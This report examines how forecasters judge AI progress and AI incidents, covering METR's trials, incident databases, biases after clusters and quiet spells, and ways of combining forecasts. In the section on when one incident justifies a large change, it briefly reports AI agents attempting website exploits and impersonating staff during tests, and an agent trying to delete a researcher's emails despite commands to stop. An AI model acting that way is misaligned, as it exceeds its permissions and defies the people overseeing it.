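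METR tried to repeat the programming trial with newer tools from August 2025, but the programmers' high expectations of AI made the results unreliable. METR (2026) estimates that the 10 programmers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and that 47 new ones took 4% less, though the plausible range for each group ran from a clear speed-up to a 9% slowdown. Many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason. METR thinks the true gains are probably larger than its estimates.

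Programmers may be better at predicting which tasks AI will speed up than at predicting its average effect. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalyzed the newer data and estimated that AI reduced task time by 6% overall, but by 12% on tasks that programmers had expected it to shorten substantially.

### Whether one surprise carries over

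Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI increased the value of their work. The median answer was 2 times for March 2026 and, in retrospect, 1.3 times for March 2025. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group. They knew the earlier trial best, so their answers may show how a surprising result affects later judgements.

METR weakly favors the view that knowing about the trial made its staff more realistic. But the staff may also have given one old result too much weight, or do work that AI helps with less. Separately, METR (2026) estimated from records of seven staff members' work with an AI coding tool in January 2026 that they finished those tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without it. The estimate covers only tasks they chose to give to the tool, and METR regards it as an upper limit, so it doesn't show whether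 the staff's survey answers were too low.

There is little sign that the trial changed most other respondents' memory of early 2025. Producing 1.3 times as much value is equivalent to doing the same work in about 23% less time, which is close to what the programmers in the trial had believed. The respondents might still be right, since they did different work and the survey asked about value, not speed. They expected the figure to reach only 2.5 times by March 2027, a smaller rise than they had reported for the year before.

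A surprising result should change a forecast on a related question only to the extent that the two have a common cause. The slowdown in the trial was a good reason to doubt other programmers' reports of their own speed in 2025. It was a weaker reason to expect general AI to arrive later, though it was among the evidence Eli Lifland had seen when he added two years to his forecast in July 2025. It was weaker still as evidence about 2026, because the trial had tested older tools.

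Forecasters may also apply what they learned from one kind of question to another where it doesn't hold. By the time of the Active Site survey, AI had beaten expectations on many written tests, including the virology test. A forecaster who expected more of AI because of those results would probably have raised their forecast for novices in a laboratory, making it less accurate. No survey has measured whether this happened, but it would explain how experts could underestimate AI on the virology test and still be too optimistic about the trial.

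### Feedback on outcomes and on calibration

With outcome feedback, a forecaster learns what happened on a question, while with calibration feedback they learn how often events happened when they forecast a particular probability. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to 40 separate events, about 4 should happen. If 9 happen, luck is an unlikely explanation, because the chance of 9 or more would be under 2% if the 10% forecasts were right. The forecaster should probably say 20% in similar cases.

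People can't learn that from a single outcome. A forecaster will overreact if they treat every unlikely event that happens as a mistake, and will never improve if they always blame luck. In the experiment on streaks by Herold and colleagues, participants were instead told how many of their answers were right, which shows how well they did but not whether they were too optimistic or too pessimistic.

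Professional economic forecasters respond to their errors. *Minimizing Errors or Surprises?* (2024) tests whether they adjust each new forecast by some fraction of the last error, much as the Kalman filter does, and finds adjustments in the expected direction for all 21 economic series. For eight series, the estimated adjustment was larger than the error itself. For example, a forecaster who predicted 2% growth and saw 3% would forecast above 3% next time. This could be overreaction or a sensible response to a trend, and the simple model can't distinguish between the two.

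People who forecast AI get little feedback on their calibration, and the feedback they do get can mislead them if it averages over different kinds of questions. Someone who underestimates benchmark scores and overestimates AI's practical effects could look well calibrated overall because the errors cancel out, as opposite errors did in the 2023 Metaculus tournament. Scoring each kind of question separately would reveal the problem, but each score would then be based on fewer outcomes.

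Calibration feedback is almost useless for rare disasters. If forecasters correctly gave a 0.3% chance to each of a thousand separate outbreaks, only about three would happen, and nobody makes that many independent forecasts about outbreaks. Trials like Active Site's produce results within months, but only on a related question, so forecasters still have to judge how much a novice's success in the laboratory should affect their estimate of epidemic risk.

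## How do people judge the rate of AI incidents after a cluster or a quiet spell?

Nobody appears to have run a controlled study of how people's forecasts of AI incidents change after an incident. The closest evidence comes from studies of flood insurance, near misses and laboratory gambles. It suggests that a disaster alarms people, and that the alarm fades over the following quiet years even if the risk stays the same. Near misses can make people bolder. It is hard to tell whether forecasters make these mistakes about AI, because the incident record is only a rough guide to changes in the true rate.

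### Where the counts come from

Human editors at the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, review each submission and decide whether AI played a large enough part for it to be included. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, this produces better records than an automated system would, but the editors add cases slowly and cover English-language media and well-publicised events best.

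The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs the other main record. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. One language model discards events that seem unrelated to AI harms. A larger model labels the rest as incidents, where AI led to harm, or hazards, where it plausibly could. Another model then checks whether the monitor already has an entry for the event.

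The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* picks up far more cases, but its entries vary a lot in importance. In early December 2026, six of its nine latest entries were hazards, and one of those was just a warning from Elon Musk that AI could cause human extinction. Another entry concerned Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, which the company had agreed to more than a year earlier. The monitor adds new articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage can show up as a separate event.

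Stanford HAI counts 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. TechRound reports 346 for 2025 from the same database. The totals probably differ because editors keep adding cases from past years. The OECD's monthly count of incidents, which excludes hazards, peaked at 435 in January 2026.

There is no full count for 2026 yet, but the database numbers incidents in the order editors add them, so its regular roundups and the latest number on its website in mid-November show how fast the list has grown.

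| Period | New incident numbers | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 | 36 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 | 36 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 | 49 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | 210 | 60 |

Daniel Atherton, who edits the database, warns in *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) against reading the last two rows as a cluster of harms. He noticed AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election and searched back through local news for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July concern Kosovo. Of the first 122 in that batch, only 41 have dates in those three months. Another 31 happened earlier in 2026, 47 happened before 2026, and three have no date.

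The same delay can make a period look quieter than it was. Several notable events involving AI agents took place near the end of July, but editors processed them after the cutoff for that roundup. A forecaster who read it in August would have seen fewer July events than had occurred.

### Use, reporting and harm

The count rose 55% between 2024 and 2025, but that alone doesn't show whether AI use became more harmful, because the count also depends on how much people use AI and what share of harms is reported. If use doubled and the share reported stayed the same, each use became about 22% less likely to cause a recorded harm. If use grew by 20% and the share reported grew by 10%, harm per use rose by about 18%.

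Other evidence is mixed. In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Organisations that already had problems may have been using AI more, or monitoring it more closely. The OECD says incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news. That doesn't show AI has become safer, because news about AI companies and products may have grown faster.

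The records certainly miss many cases. Companies rarely share theirs because a written account of a harm could help someone sue them, according to Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026). Governments also collect little data, partly because it could expose powerful companies to lawsuits. The European Union's AI Act and a Californian law require companies to report incidents to the authorities, but only the most serious ones.

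If legislators extend these duties and publish the results, the count will jump even if the harm doesn't change. Forecasters can anticipate this jump and allow for it. They could more easily overlook a fall in reporting, for example if companies disclosed less for fear of lawsuits.

The mix of incidents has also changed. In MIT's classification of the database, fraud and scams made up a growing share of incidents between 2021 and 2025, while a shrinking share came from AI systems that weren't capable or robust enough for their task. Systems that generate images, video or voices now account for about half of all reported incidents. Much of the growth therefore seems to come from people misusing tools that work well. That growth is weaker evidence for forecasts of malfunctions than for forecasts of fraud.

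### Statistical forecasts of the count

The most detailed statistical forecast comes from a small project of 2025 and 2026 that began at a forecasting hackathon. Its researchers fitted a model to the AI Incident Database, mainly using Poisson regression, which here assumes that the expected count grows by a roughly constant factor each year. They let the growth rate change in 2021 and gave recent years more weight. The model's median forecast rises about 45% a year, from 302 incidents in 2025 to 438 in 2026 and 1,902 in 2030.

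The researchers describe this as a 6- to 11-fold increase within five years, based on their 90% interval for 2030 of about 1,250 to 2,500. But they compare that interval with 215, the 2024 total in their data. Compared with the 302 they forecast for 2025, the increase would be about 4- to 8-fold.

To test the model, they forecast each year from 2022 to 2024 using only earlier data. Their naive baseline took the average of the previous three years and scaled it up by the average recent growth rate. The model's forecasts were off by an average of 15.7 incidents (10.6%), and the baseline's by 26.4 (14.3%).

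The model's whole advantage over the baseline came from 2024, when the model forecast 204, the baseline forecast 160, and the actual count was 215. The baseline was closer in both 2022 and 2023. Assuming that 2023's growth rate (from 98 to 149) would repeat would have given a forecast of 227 for 2024, about as accurate as the model's.

The 90% intervals are also less well tested than they look, because the researchers used the same three years to tune and check them. The researchers adjusted an uncertainty setting until the intervals contained all three results. Even intervals that contained the truth only 60% of the time would contain all three results about 22% of the time.

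The first new result, Stanford HAI's count of 362 incidents for 2025, was 20% above the model's median forecast of 302, though some of the gap reflects entries that editors added later. HAI's total for 2024 is 8% higher than the one in the project's data. The model's forecasts were also too low in all three test years.

The model gives extra weight to any category of incident whose share has just jumped, which makes sense when a new kind of misuse is spreading. But it would also treat Atherton's search through Kosovo's news as a surge in political misinformation. A quiet year can't lower the forecast, because the researchers don't allow it to fall for any category. They acknowledge that the real count would probably level off once most people had adopted AI.

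### Alarm that fades after a flood

People often judge a rare risk by the last time it happened. Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, studied how many households bought flood insurance in communities across the United States. The number of policies rose by about 9% in the year after a large flood, then returned to its earlier level over about a decade.

A long record should make people react much less to a new event or a quiet spell. Suppose a town has had 5 floods in 50 years, a rate of 10% a year. After another flood the next year, the estimate should rise to 6 in 51, or about 12%. After ten quiet years, it should be back at about 10%. A resident who remembers only the last ten years, with one flood before the new one, would go from 10% to 20% and then, after ten quiet years, to zero. Gallagher found that the insurance data best fit a model in which people learn sensibly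 from the floods they know about but have forgotten or never heard of older ones.

Insurance purchases are only an indirect measure of what people expect, partly because US rules require some flood victims who accept federal aid to buy insurance. Gallagher also found that purchases rose in unflooded communities in the same television market as flooded ones. The increase was about a third as large as in the flooded communities, and the aid requirement can't explain it. Seeing a disaster on the news was apparently enough to change some people's behaviour.

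If the public reacts to AI incidents in the same way, forecasts will rise everywhere after a widely reported case and drift down as coverage fades. Professional forecasters have less excuse for this, because they can easily check a public list of past incidents. But the list covers only a few years of heavy AI use, so even a careful forecaster should react more to a new incident than a town with a century of flood records should react to a new flood.

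### Near misses that reassure

A cluster of events can also make people less cautious if none of them ends badly. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* with a simulated Mars rover mission. Participants had to decide whether to drive on or wait, knowing that a severe sandstorm was 95% likely and that such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels.

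Half of the participants learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. About three quarters of this group chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others. Both groups knew that the chance of failure was 40%, but the people who knew the rover had survived earlier storms were more comfortable with that risk.

So a survey of forecasts could miss the effect of near misses. If AI developers reacted like the rover's managers, they might relax their precautions after ten near misses while still giving the same probability of a serious accident as before.

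The earlier storms could also have been evidence about the risk. If the 40% figure had come from just ten previous storms, three safe crossings would lower it to about 31%. That drop would not justify the jump from 13% to 75% in the share of people who drove on.

Near misses are common in AI security. On 1 December 2026 the OECD's monitor listed AI-driven attacks on two Greek ministries, which security teams stopped before they did harm. Suppose an agency stops 40 such attacks in a year, and its own tests suggest that about 1 in 100 gets through. It should expect 0.4 successful attacks a year. If the number of attempts doubles to 80 and none succeeds, the forecast for the following year should rise to nearly 0.8. The 80 successful defences are only weak evidence that the tests overestimated the failure rate, because a 1% failure rate would produce 80 in a row about 45% of the time. But people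 who look only at outcomes would feel safer after two years without a breach.

### Rare events and quiet spells

People also underestimate rare events when they learn about them from experience. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) had people choose between pairs of gambles. One pair offered a certain loss of 3 or a 10% chance of losing 32. The 10% gamble is slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2.

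Some participants read these odds. Others could only click two unlabelled buttons, as often as they liked, and see what each produced. Of those who read the odds, 36% chose the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by clicking.

Much of the difference came from small samples, and recent results also had more influence than earlier ones. People typically clicked each button about seven times, and seven tries at a 10% risk produce no loss about 48% of the time. Similarly, if a serious AI incident had a 10% chance each quarter, nearly half of all seven-quarter periods would pass without one, and someone judging from those quarters alone would think the risk was close to zero.

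These findings lead to different predictions about AI. Gallagher's finding predicts that people will be alarmed after a cluster of harmful events, then grow complacent as the events recede. The experiment with gambles predicts that they will be complacent after a quiet spell but react strongly when the rare event is among the latest results. The rover experiment predicts that they will be complacent during a cluster of near misses, when an outside observer might expect alarm.

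How people learn about a risk also affects how they judge it. People who read a stated probability of a rare event tend to choose as if it were higher than it is. Someone who follows news and reports about AI disasters is closer to these readers, while someone who uses a chatbot every day without trouble is closer to the people who clicked. The same quiet year could therefore leave the first person too worried and the second too relaxed. None of the three studies would support the gambler's fallacy prediction that people expect an incident because one seems overdue.

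### Prediction platforms

Forecasting platforms have asked about AI disasters for years. In early 2025 Metaculus forecasters gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would kill at least 100 people or cause $1 billion of damage before 2032, and a 25% chance that one would kill 1,000 people or cause $200 billion of damage. Nobody seems to have published an analysis of how such forecasts changed around the time of particular incidents.

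If the annual risk were constant, a year with no such disaster should lower a seven-year forecast of 80% to about 75% for the remaining six years, and one of 25% to about 22%. A forecast that fell much further could be a sign of complacency, and one that stayed at 80% should reflect some new reason to worry.

Both Metaculus questions require an AI system to behave unexpectedly and exclude disasters that people cause deliberately. The AI Incident Database added 27 incidents of scams and impersonation and 25 of political influence operations between May and July 2026. That cluster should barely change a forecast about malfunctions. The 18 incidents involving robotaxis, delivery robots and other physical systems are more relevant.

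Some of the odds are too noisy to test for reactions to incidents. At one point, traders on Manifold put the chance of an AI disaster killing at least 10,000 people at 56%, and the chance of one killing at least 1,000 at 55%. The first chance can't be higher than the second, because any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. Each market had fewer than 15 traders, so a single trader could cause a jump of several points after an incident.

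Traders also have little reason to update a question that won't pay out for years, so an incident may leave the price unchanged even if their opinions have shifted. The Manifold market on a disaster that kills at least 100,000 people by 2029 had 28 traders, and its price had been fairly stable for months. That could mean traders had seen nothing important or that few were paying attention.

### Surveys of concern

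Public surveys provide longer series, though they measure feelings instead of probability estimates. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked American adults whether the growing use of AI makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023 and was still 50% in 2025.

Public concern about AI jumped in the months after ChatGPT made the technology familiar, then stayed flat while the number of recorded incidents more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. Concern doesn't seem to follow the incident count closely. But a yearly survey could miss a rise in alarm that lasted only a few weeks, and concern can also come from things incident databases don't measure, such as fear of losing a job.

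### The outages of November 2026

A cluster can change opinions even when its link to AI is doubtful. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, separate failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a common cause or a cyberattack.

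AI was indirectly involved. Organisations were rushing to fix security flaws that AI had discovered, and rushed fixes can break things. The US director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on such a fix. The OECD's definition of an incident includes AI use that "directly or indirectly" leads to disruption of critical infrastructure, so this outage might qualify even though no AI system malfunctioned. The AI Incident Database's editors could reasonably exclude it.

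The outages should have changed forecasts only modestly. Suppose someone thought there was a 10% chance that AI was making large outages more common, and that a week like this was twice as likely if AI was doing so. The week would raise their estimate to 18%. The investigators' report that they found no link would then bring the estimate back to 10%, if such a report was half as likely when AI was to blame.

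People might not complete the second step, because a run of dramatic failures attracts more attention than a statement that investigators found nothing. Researchers could test this by asking the same people for forecasts before the outages, during them and after the official findings. No such survey seems to exist for that week.

The NSA case is still a reason to expect more outages soon, because AI will keep finding flaws that organisations have to fix quickly. Someone could therefore raise their forecast for outages but not for AI malfunctions.

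### When one incident justifies a large change

Overreaction is easiest to identify when the kind of event is familiar. After 27 scams in three months, one more raises the estimated rate by less than 4%. An incident that reveals a new kind of failure can justify a much larger change, because forecasters may have doubted that such a failure could happen.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that AI agents attack outside organisations' systems without instructions about once in 50 years, and a 10% chance that they do so about twice a year. The chance of at least one such attack in the coming year is then about 10%. If exactly one happens that year, the forecast for the following year should rise to about 53%. This fivefold increase follows from Bayes' rule and doesn't require recency bias.

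A case from late October 2026 shows how hard this can be to apply. AI agents interacted with Epoch AI's website and staff during safety tests by another firm, Trajectory Labs, and Epoch AI had not approved the first of the three events. According to the AI Incident Database, the agents attempted exploits on the website and impersonated staff. Trajectory Labs identified the agents as publicly available models, so the behaviour might not be confined to an experimental system. But the test may have encouraged such behaviour, which makes the case weaker evidence about ordinary use.

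The October case was also not the first in which an AI agent went further than people wanted. In February 2026, an agent reportedly tried to delete a Meta safety researcher's emails despite commands to stop. Whether the October case was a new kind of failure depends on whether forecasters group it with that one or put attacks on outside organisations in a separate category.

Almost any incident looks new if the category is narrow enough. In the first four months of 2026, Waymo robotaxis reportedly drove onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix, into a flooded road in San Antonio and into closed construction zones on freeways. Someone who treats each as the first of its kind will make three large revisions, while someone who groups them as robotaxis entering roads they should avoid will make at most one, followed by smaller ones. Forecasters can limit this problem by choosing their categories before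 the next incident and by asking whether the cause is specific to one product or likely to affect many systems.

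## Does combining forecasts correct these errors?

Combining forecasts removes much of the random error in individual judgements, but it can't remove a mistake that most people make in the same direction. Most groups of forecasters have underestimated gains on AI benchmarks, so adding more people like them would have helped little. The method of combining also matters, because some methods respond to news much faster than others.

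### Individual noise and shared mistakes

Suppose a group averages its members' predictions of a benchmark score. Each person's error is the sum of a bias b that everyone shares and an individual error with a standard deviation of s. If the individual errors are independent, the average of n forecasts has a mean squared error of b² + s²/n. Only the second term shrinks as the group grows.

With a shared bias of 10 points and an individual spread of 20, one person's typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is √(100 + 400), or 22.4 points. Averaging 25 people's forecasts reduces this to √(100 + 16), or 10.8 points, and averaging 100 reduces it to 10.2. Adding more people cannot reduce it below the shared bias of 10.

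Averaging forecasts may or may not remove recency bias and the gambler's fallacy. If half of a group expects a run of strong releases to continue and the other half thinks a pause is due, their errors largely cancel, but if most of the group expects a pause, the error stays in the average.

Averaging seems to remove some overreaction. Augenblick and Rabin found much less excess movement in betting prices than in individual forecasts, although the two datasets covered different events. Averaging can also turn overreaction into underreaction, as Bordalo and colleagues found with professional economic forecasts.

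Experts disagree widely about AI, which leaves a lot of individual error for averaging to remove. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for 49%. If variation means variance, the full spread of opinion is about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's own range.

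A published median doesn't show how much the forecasters disagreed or whether they shared a bias. The panel's median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, but a quarter of the experts said more than 81% and another quarter said less than 30%. Forecasters who disagree widely can still share a bias. The panel's members also disagreed about METR's time horizon, yet most of them expected it to grow more slowly than it did.

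### Results on AI questions

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast in the 2022 persuasion tournament was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants. That is roughly the gap between a typical participant and one in the top sixth. There was weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, but the median did not beat trend extrapolation.

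The gain was measured across all 38 resolved questions, including those on climate technology and weapons. On the four AI questions, combining the superforecasters' forecasts could not help much, because as a group they expected too little progress.

In the AI tournament on Metaculus, where 25 to 100 people forecast each question, Prieto found no correlation between the number of forecasters and the accuracy of the combined forecast. An earlier analysis of more Metaculus questions found that accuracy rose with the number of forecasters, but Prieto thinks time probably confounds that result, because older questions have both more forecasters and more information.

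Prieto's finding matches what the formula implies for groups of this size. In the example above, going from 25 people to 100 reduces the typical error by only 0.6 points. The bigger problem is that the tournament's combined forecasts were too low on benchmarks as a whole, and adding more forecasters with the same views would not have changed that.

### How each method responds to a release

Suppose 100 people each give an AI milestone a 20% chance of arriving by some date. A new model comes out, 30 of them raise their forecast to 60%, and the other 70 don't visit the forecasting site that week. The group's forecast then depends heavily on the method used to combine the individual forecasts.

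| Method | Before the release | After the release |
|---|---|---|
| Median of everyone | 20% | 20% |
| Average of everyone | 20% | 32% |
| Median of the newest fifth of forecasts | 20% | 60% |
| Median weighted by track record, if the 30 hold most of the weight | 20% | 60% |
| Average, then pushed towards 0 or 1 | 11% | 24% |

If the 30 people have understood something important and 60% is right, the plain median is far too slow to change, but if they were excited by a demonstration that changes little, the median of the newest forecasts is far too high. A formula that uses only the numbers gives the same result in both cases.

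The plain median changes only when about half the group has moved, so a few people can't shift it, whether they are overreacting or are right before everyone else. It is still usually a good choice. In a sample from forecasting tournaments, *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that the median generally beat the average, which extreme forecasts can distort.

### Weighting recent forecasts

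Many forecasts on a platform are out of date, because people rarely update every forecast after every piece of news. Metaculus therefore publishes a median that gives newer forecasts more weight, so that it responds to large changes in opinion but not to outliers. The weighting speeds up the median's response equally whether the change in opinion is warranted or a fad.

Hassoun, MacKay and Powell (2025), in *Kairosis*, tested several ways of weighting forecasts on 650 Metaculus questions averaging 893 forecasts each. The plain median had a Brier score of 0.143. Keeping only the newest 20% of forecasts gave the same score, but did slightly worse on a measure that compares the methods question by question. Steadily reducing each forecast's weight as newer ones arrived scored worse, at 0.151.

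Under the fading rule, each forecast counted 10% less than the one after it, so the latest ten held about 65% of the weight even when hundreds came before them. This lost most of the benefit of having a crowd.

The three researchers did better, at 0.137, with a method that looks for changes in the pattern of forecasts. It weights each forecast by the probability that the forecast came after the latest change. For example, on a question about whether Donald Trump would remain president, a burst of new forecasts in August 2017 led the method to give earlier forecasts less than a third of the weight of later ones. When the pattern doesn't seem to have changed, the method reduces the weight of old forecasts only gradually.

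For AI questions, this method seems better than discounting old forecasts at a fixed rate, because releases arrive irregularly. But it detects only changes in opinion, not changes in the world. Hassoun and colleagues describe questions where it closely followed a crowd moving in the wrong direction, and suggest that overreaction to news may have been one reason.

### Weighting people by their track record

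Metaculus used to publish a second forecast that gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the result towards 0 or 1. When Metaculus analysed its AI questions, this forecast had a Brier score of 0.182 on 64 yes-or-no questions, against 0.207 for the recency-weighted median (lower is better). On 88 questions about dates and quantities, it did slightly worse than the median, scoring 0.103 against 0.096 on a comparable measure where lower is also better.

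Those 64 questions are too few to be conclusive. Metaculus calculated that even a perfectly calibrated crowd would score worse than 0.207 on them nearly a quarter of the time, so much of a 0.025 gap could be luck. Across all topics, the two methods scored almost the same on questions that resolved in 2021 (0.107 and 0.108). Metaculus retired the weighted version in November 2024.

Atanasov (2023) reports that the skill of the people in a crowd may matter more than how their forecasts are combined. For AI, it is hard to decide which track records are evidence of skill. Choosing people by their record on geopolitical questions, where little usually changes, may favour those who react slowly to a sudden jump in capability. Sarma and colleagues propose holding frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away and giving more weight to people who do well in them.

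Weighting forecasters by accuracy could improve forecasts of benchmarks without changing forecasts of disasters. In the persuasion tournament, participants' accuracy on resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks, so this weighting would have barely changed the group's estimates of those risks.

### Pushing the average towards 0 or 1

Forecasters call this extremising. The usual method converts the average to log-odds (the logarithm of the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) and multiplies the result by a number greater than 1. The table above uses 1.5.

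Averaged forecasts can be too close to 50%. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, describe one reason from earlier research, which is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. A person who should say 98% can err by 20 points downwards but by only 2 points upwards, so random errors pull the average towards the middle.

The other reason is that people may know different things. Suppose three forecasters start at 50%, and each learns a separate fact that justifies going to 70%. Someone who knew all three facts should say 93%, because each fact multiplies the odds by 7/3. The average of the three forecasts is only 70%, so the group underreacts even though each member updated correctly.

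After a major AI release, however, most forecasters read the same announcement. If three people reach 70% from the same facts, the right combined forecast is 70%, and pushing it to 93% would turn a reasonable reaction into an overreaction. The Metaculus results show signs of this problem. One of the researchers on the analysis said the crowd had been overconfident on the AI quantities it got most wrong, and extremising made that worse.

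### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens. If that amount is $1, a price of 30 cents implies a chance of about 30%. Traders who are often right make money, which gives them more influence over later prices. A single trader can also move the price within minutes of a release, without waiting for half the crowd to agree.

Anyone who thinks a market price has moved too far can profit by betting against it, which should limit overreaction, but this doesn't always work quickly. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices swung sharply to imply that the US Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and chose this example, so the case shows that markets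 can overreact but not how often they do.

In the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that first identified superforecasters, polls that weighted people by past performance outperformed prediction markets. Polls might have a larger advantage on long-range AI questions, where markets often have few traders and pay out years later.

### Teams and training

The Good Judgment Project won a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Its researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, with or without training. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) lists predictors of accuracy including training in probability, working in teams that shared information, time spent thinking, and frequent updating.

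A later paper on the project's data separated accuracy into bias, information and noise. According to Entropic Thoughts' summary of the paper, *Forecasting Accuracy*, training reduced noise a little and working in teams reduced it a lot. Teams also had better information on short-range forecasts and less bias on long-range ones.

The reduction in bias matters most here because averaging can't provide it. If one of ten forecasters notices that a benchmark is about to be beaten, averaging gives that person a tenth of the weight, whereas working in a team lets them show the others the evidence and change the whole forecast.

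Discussion among forecasters doesn't guarantee that these errors get corrected. Superforecasters in the persuasion tournament debated for months and still underestimated AI progress. A team may need members who start with different views. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) found that accuracy improved when three different AI models reviewed one another's forecasts, but not when three copies of the same model did.

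The training took about an hour and covered how to find base rates, combine conflicting sources and update on new information. It improved accuracy by 8% to 10% in each of the project's four seasons. Each time they revised a forecast, trained forecasters changed it by 12% less than untrained ones did.

### Small steps and sudden jumps

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, examined how 515 of the project's forecasters revised their predictions on 481 questions. They measured each person's revision habits on half of the questions they attempted and their accuracy on the other half. People who made frequent, small changes were about half a standard deviation more accurate than average, and those who made rare, large changes were about half a standard deviation less accurate.

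The average forecaster made two forecasts per question and changed their forecast by 20 percentage points at a time, while superforecasters made about five and changed theirs by 11 points.

Forecasters who revised in small steps did well mainly because their first forecasts were better and needed less correction, so their success doesn't mean that people should make smaller revisions. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each revision had been smaller or larger. Making every revision 30% smaller worsened the scores by up to 4%, while making them 20% to 30% larger improved the scores by about 0.3%, so by this test forecasters underreacted slightly.

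The belief-movement test gave a different result on the same data. People moved their forecasts too much on average, and only those who took small steps moved them by about the right amount. Overconfident first forecasts could produce both results. Someone who starts at 90% on an event that won't happen has to move a long way, which the test counts as excess movement, and may still stop at 20%.

The researchers warn that their findings may not hold where large shifts are much more common, as in sport or drug trials. But they found the same pattern when they separately analysed questions that ended in change and those where the status quo held, and the tournament covered upheavals such as the Arab Spring.

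Forecasting AI benchmarks is more like forecasting drug trials than most geopolitical events, because one announcement can settle the question. Someone who gave a 10% chance to the MATH record passing 50% by mid-2023 should have gone to 100% on the day Google announced Minerva. At 11 points per revision, the superforecasters' average, getting there would have taken nine revisions. Small revisions suit forecasts of general AI better, because each release is only one piece of evidence about a distant event.

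Checking for news often should help with both kinds of question, but a good first forecast should help more. For a benchmark, that forecast should cover a wide range of scores and allow a real chance of a jump.

### Adding simple trend rules

Nobody appears to have published a systematic test of blending human forecasts with trend extrapolation on AI benchmarks. A blend could have helped on SWE-bench Verified, where the average of the no-change forecast (71.7%) and the AI Digest respondents' median (88%) is about 80%, close to the 2025 result of 80.9%.

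For MATH in 2022, the no-change forecast and the human forecast were both so far below the result that no average of the two could have come close. Averaging works when the two forecasts err in opposite directions, and forecasters can't know in advance whether they will.

Atanasov and colleagues cite a study of experts who adjusted the forecasts of statistical models. Small adjustments made the forecasts less accurate, and large ones made them more accurate, perhaps because people make large changes only when they have a strong reason. A forecaster who starts from a trend line on an AI benchmark might do best to leave it unchanged unless they know of a specific reason to change it, such as a coming shortage of chips or a low ceiling on the score.

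### Adding AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast almost as well as skilled people on short-range questions. In a Metaculus tournament from January to April 2026, the median forecast of ten professionals beat the combined forecast of ten leading bots across 99 questions, by a margin that could easily be luck. The gap was like giving the true outcome an 80% chance rather than 79%. In spring 2025, it was more like 80% against 65%.

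Teams of two to ten bots did better than the single best bot, larger teams did worse, and adding weak bots beyond about 50 made little further difference. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that averaging ten AI forecasts was much better than using one, but that forecasts after the first few added little.

Which forecasters are combined can matter more than how many. Peng and colleagues tested whether two weaker AI forecasters, when combined, could match the strongest in their group. At least one pair did in 11 of 16 groups. Each group had about 70 pairs, so some of these successes may be luck, but *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives a plausible reason for them, which is that a weaker forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the others' can add more than a stronger one that makes the same errors as the others.

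Combining human and AI forecasts has had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes one study in which AI models became 17% to 28% more accurate after seeing the median human forecast, and another in which mixed groups beat groups of only people or only AI. But in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), which tested predictions about new business ventures, combining the best human's judgements with the best AI model's produced less accurate predictions than the model's alone.

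An AI forecaster adds nothing to a combined forecast if it copies a source already included. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that some AI models had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, its forecasting test. Some of the test's questions come from prediction markets, and the models have access to the market's price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had clearly beaten the price. The superforecasters' median was one of the two that came closest.

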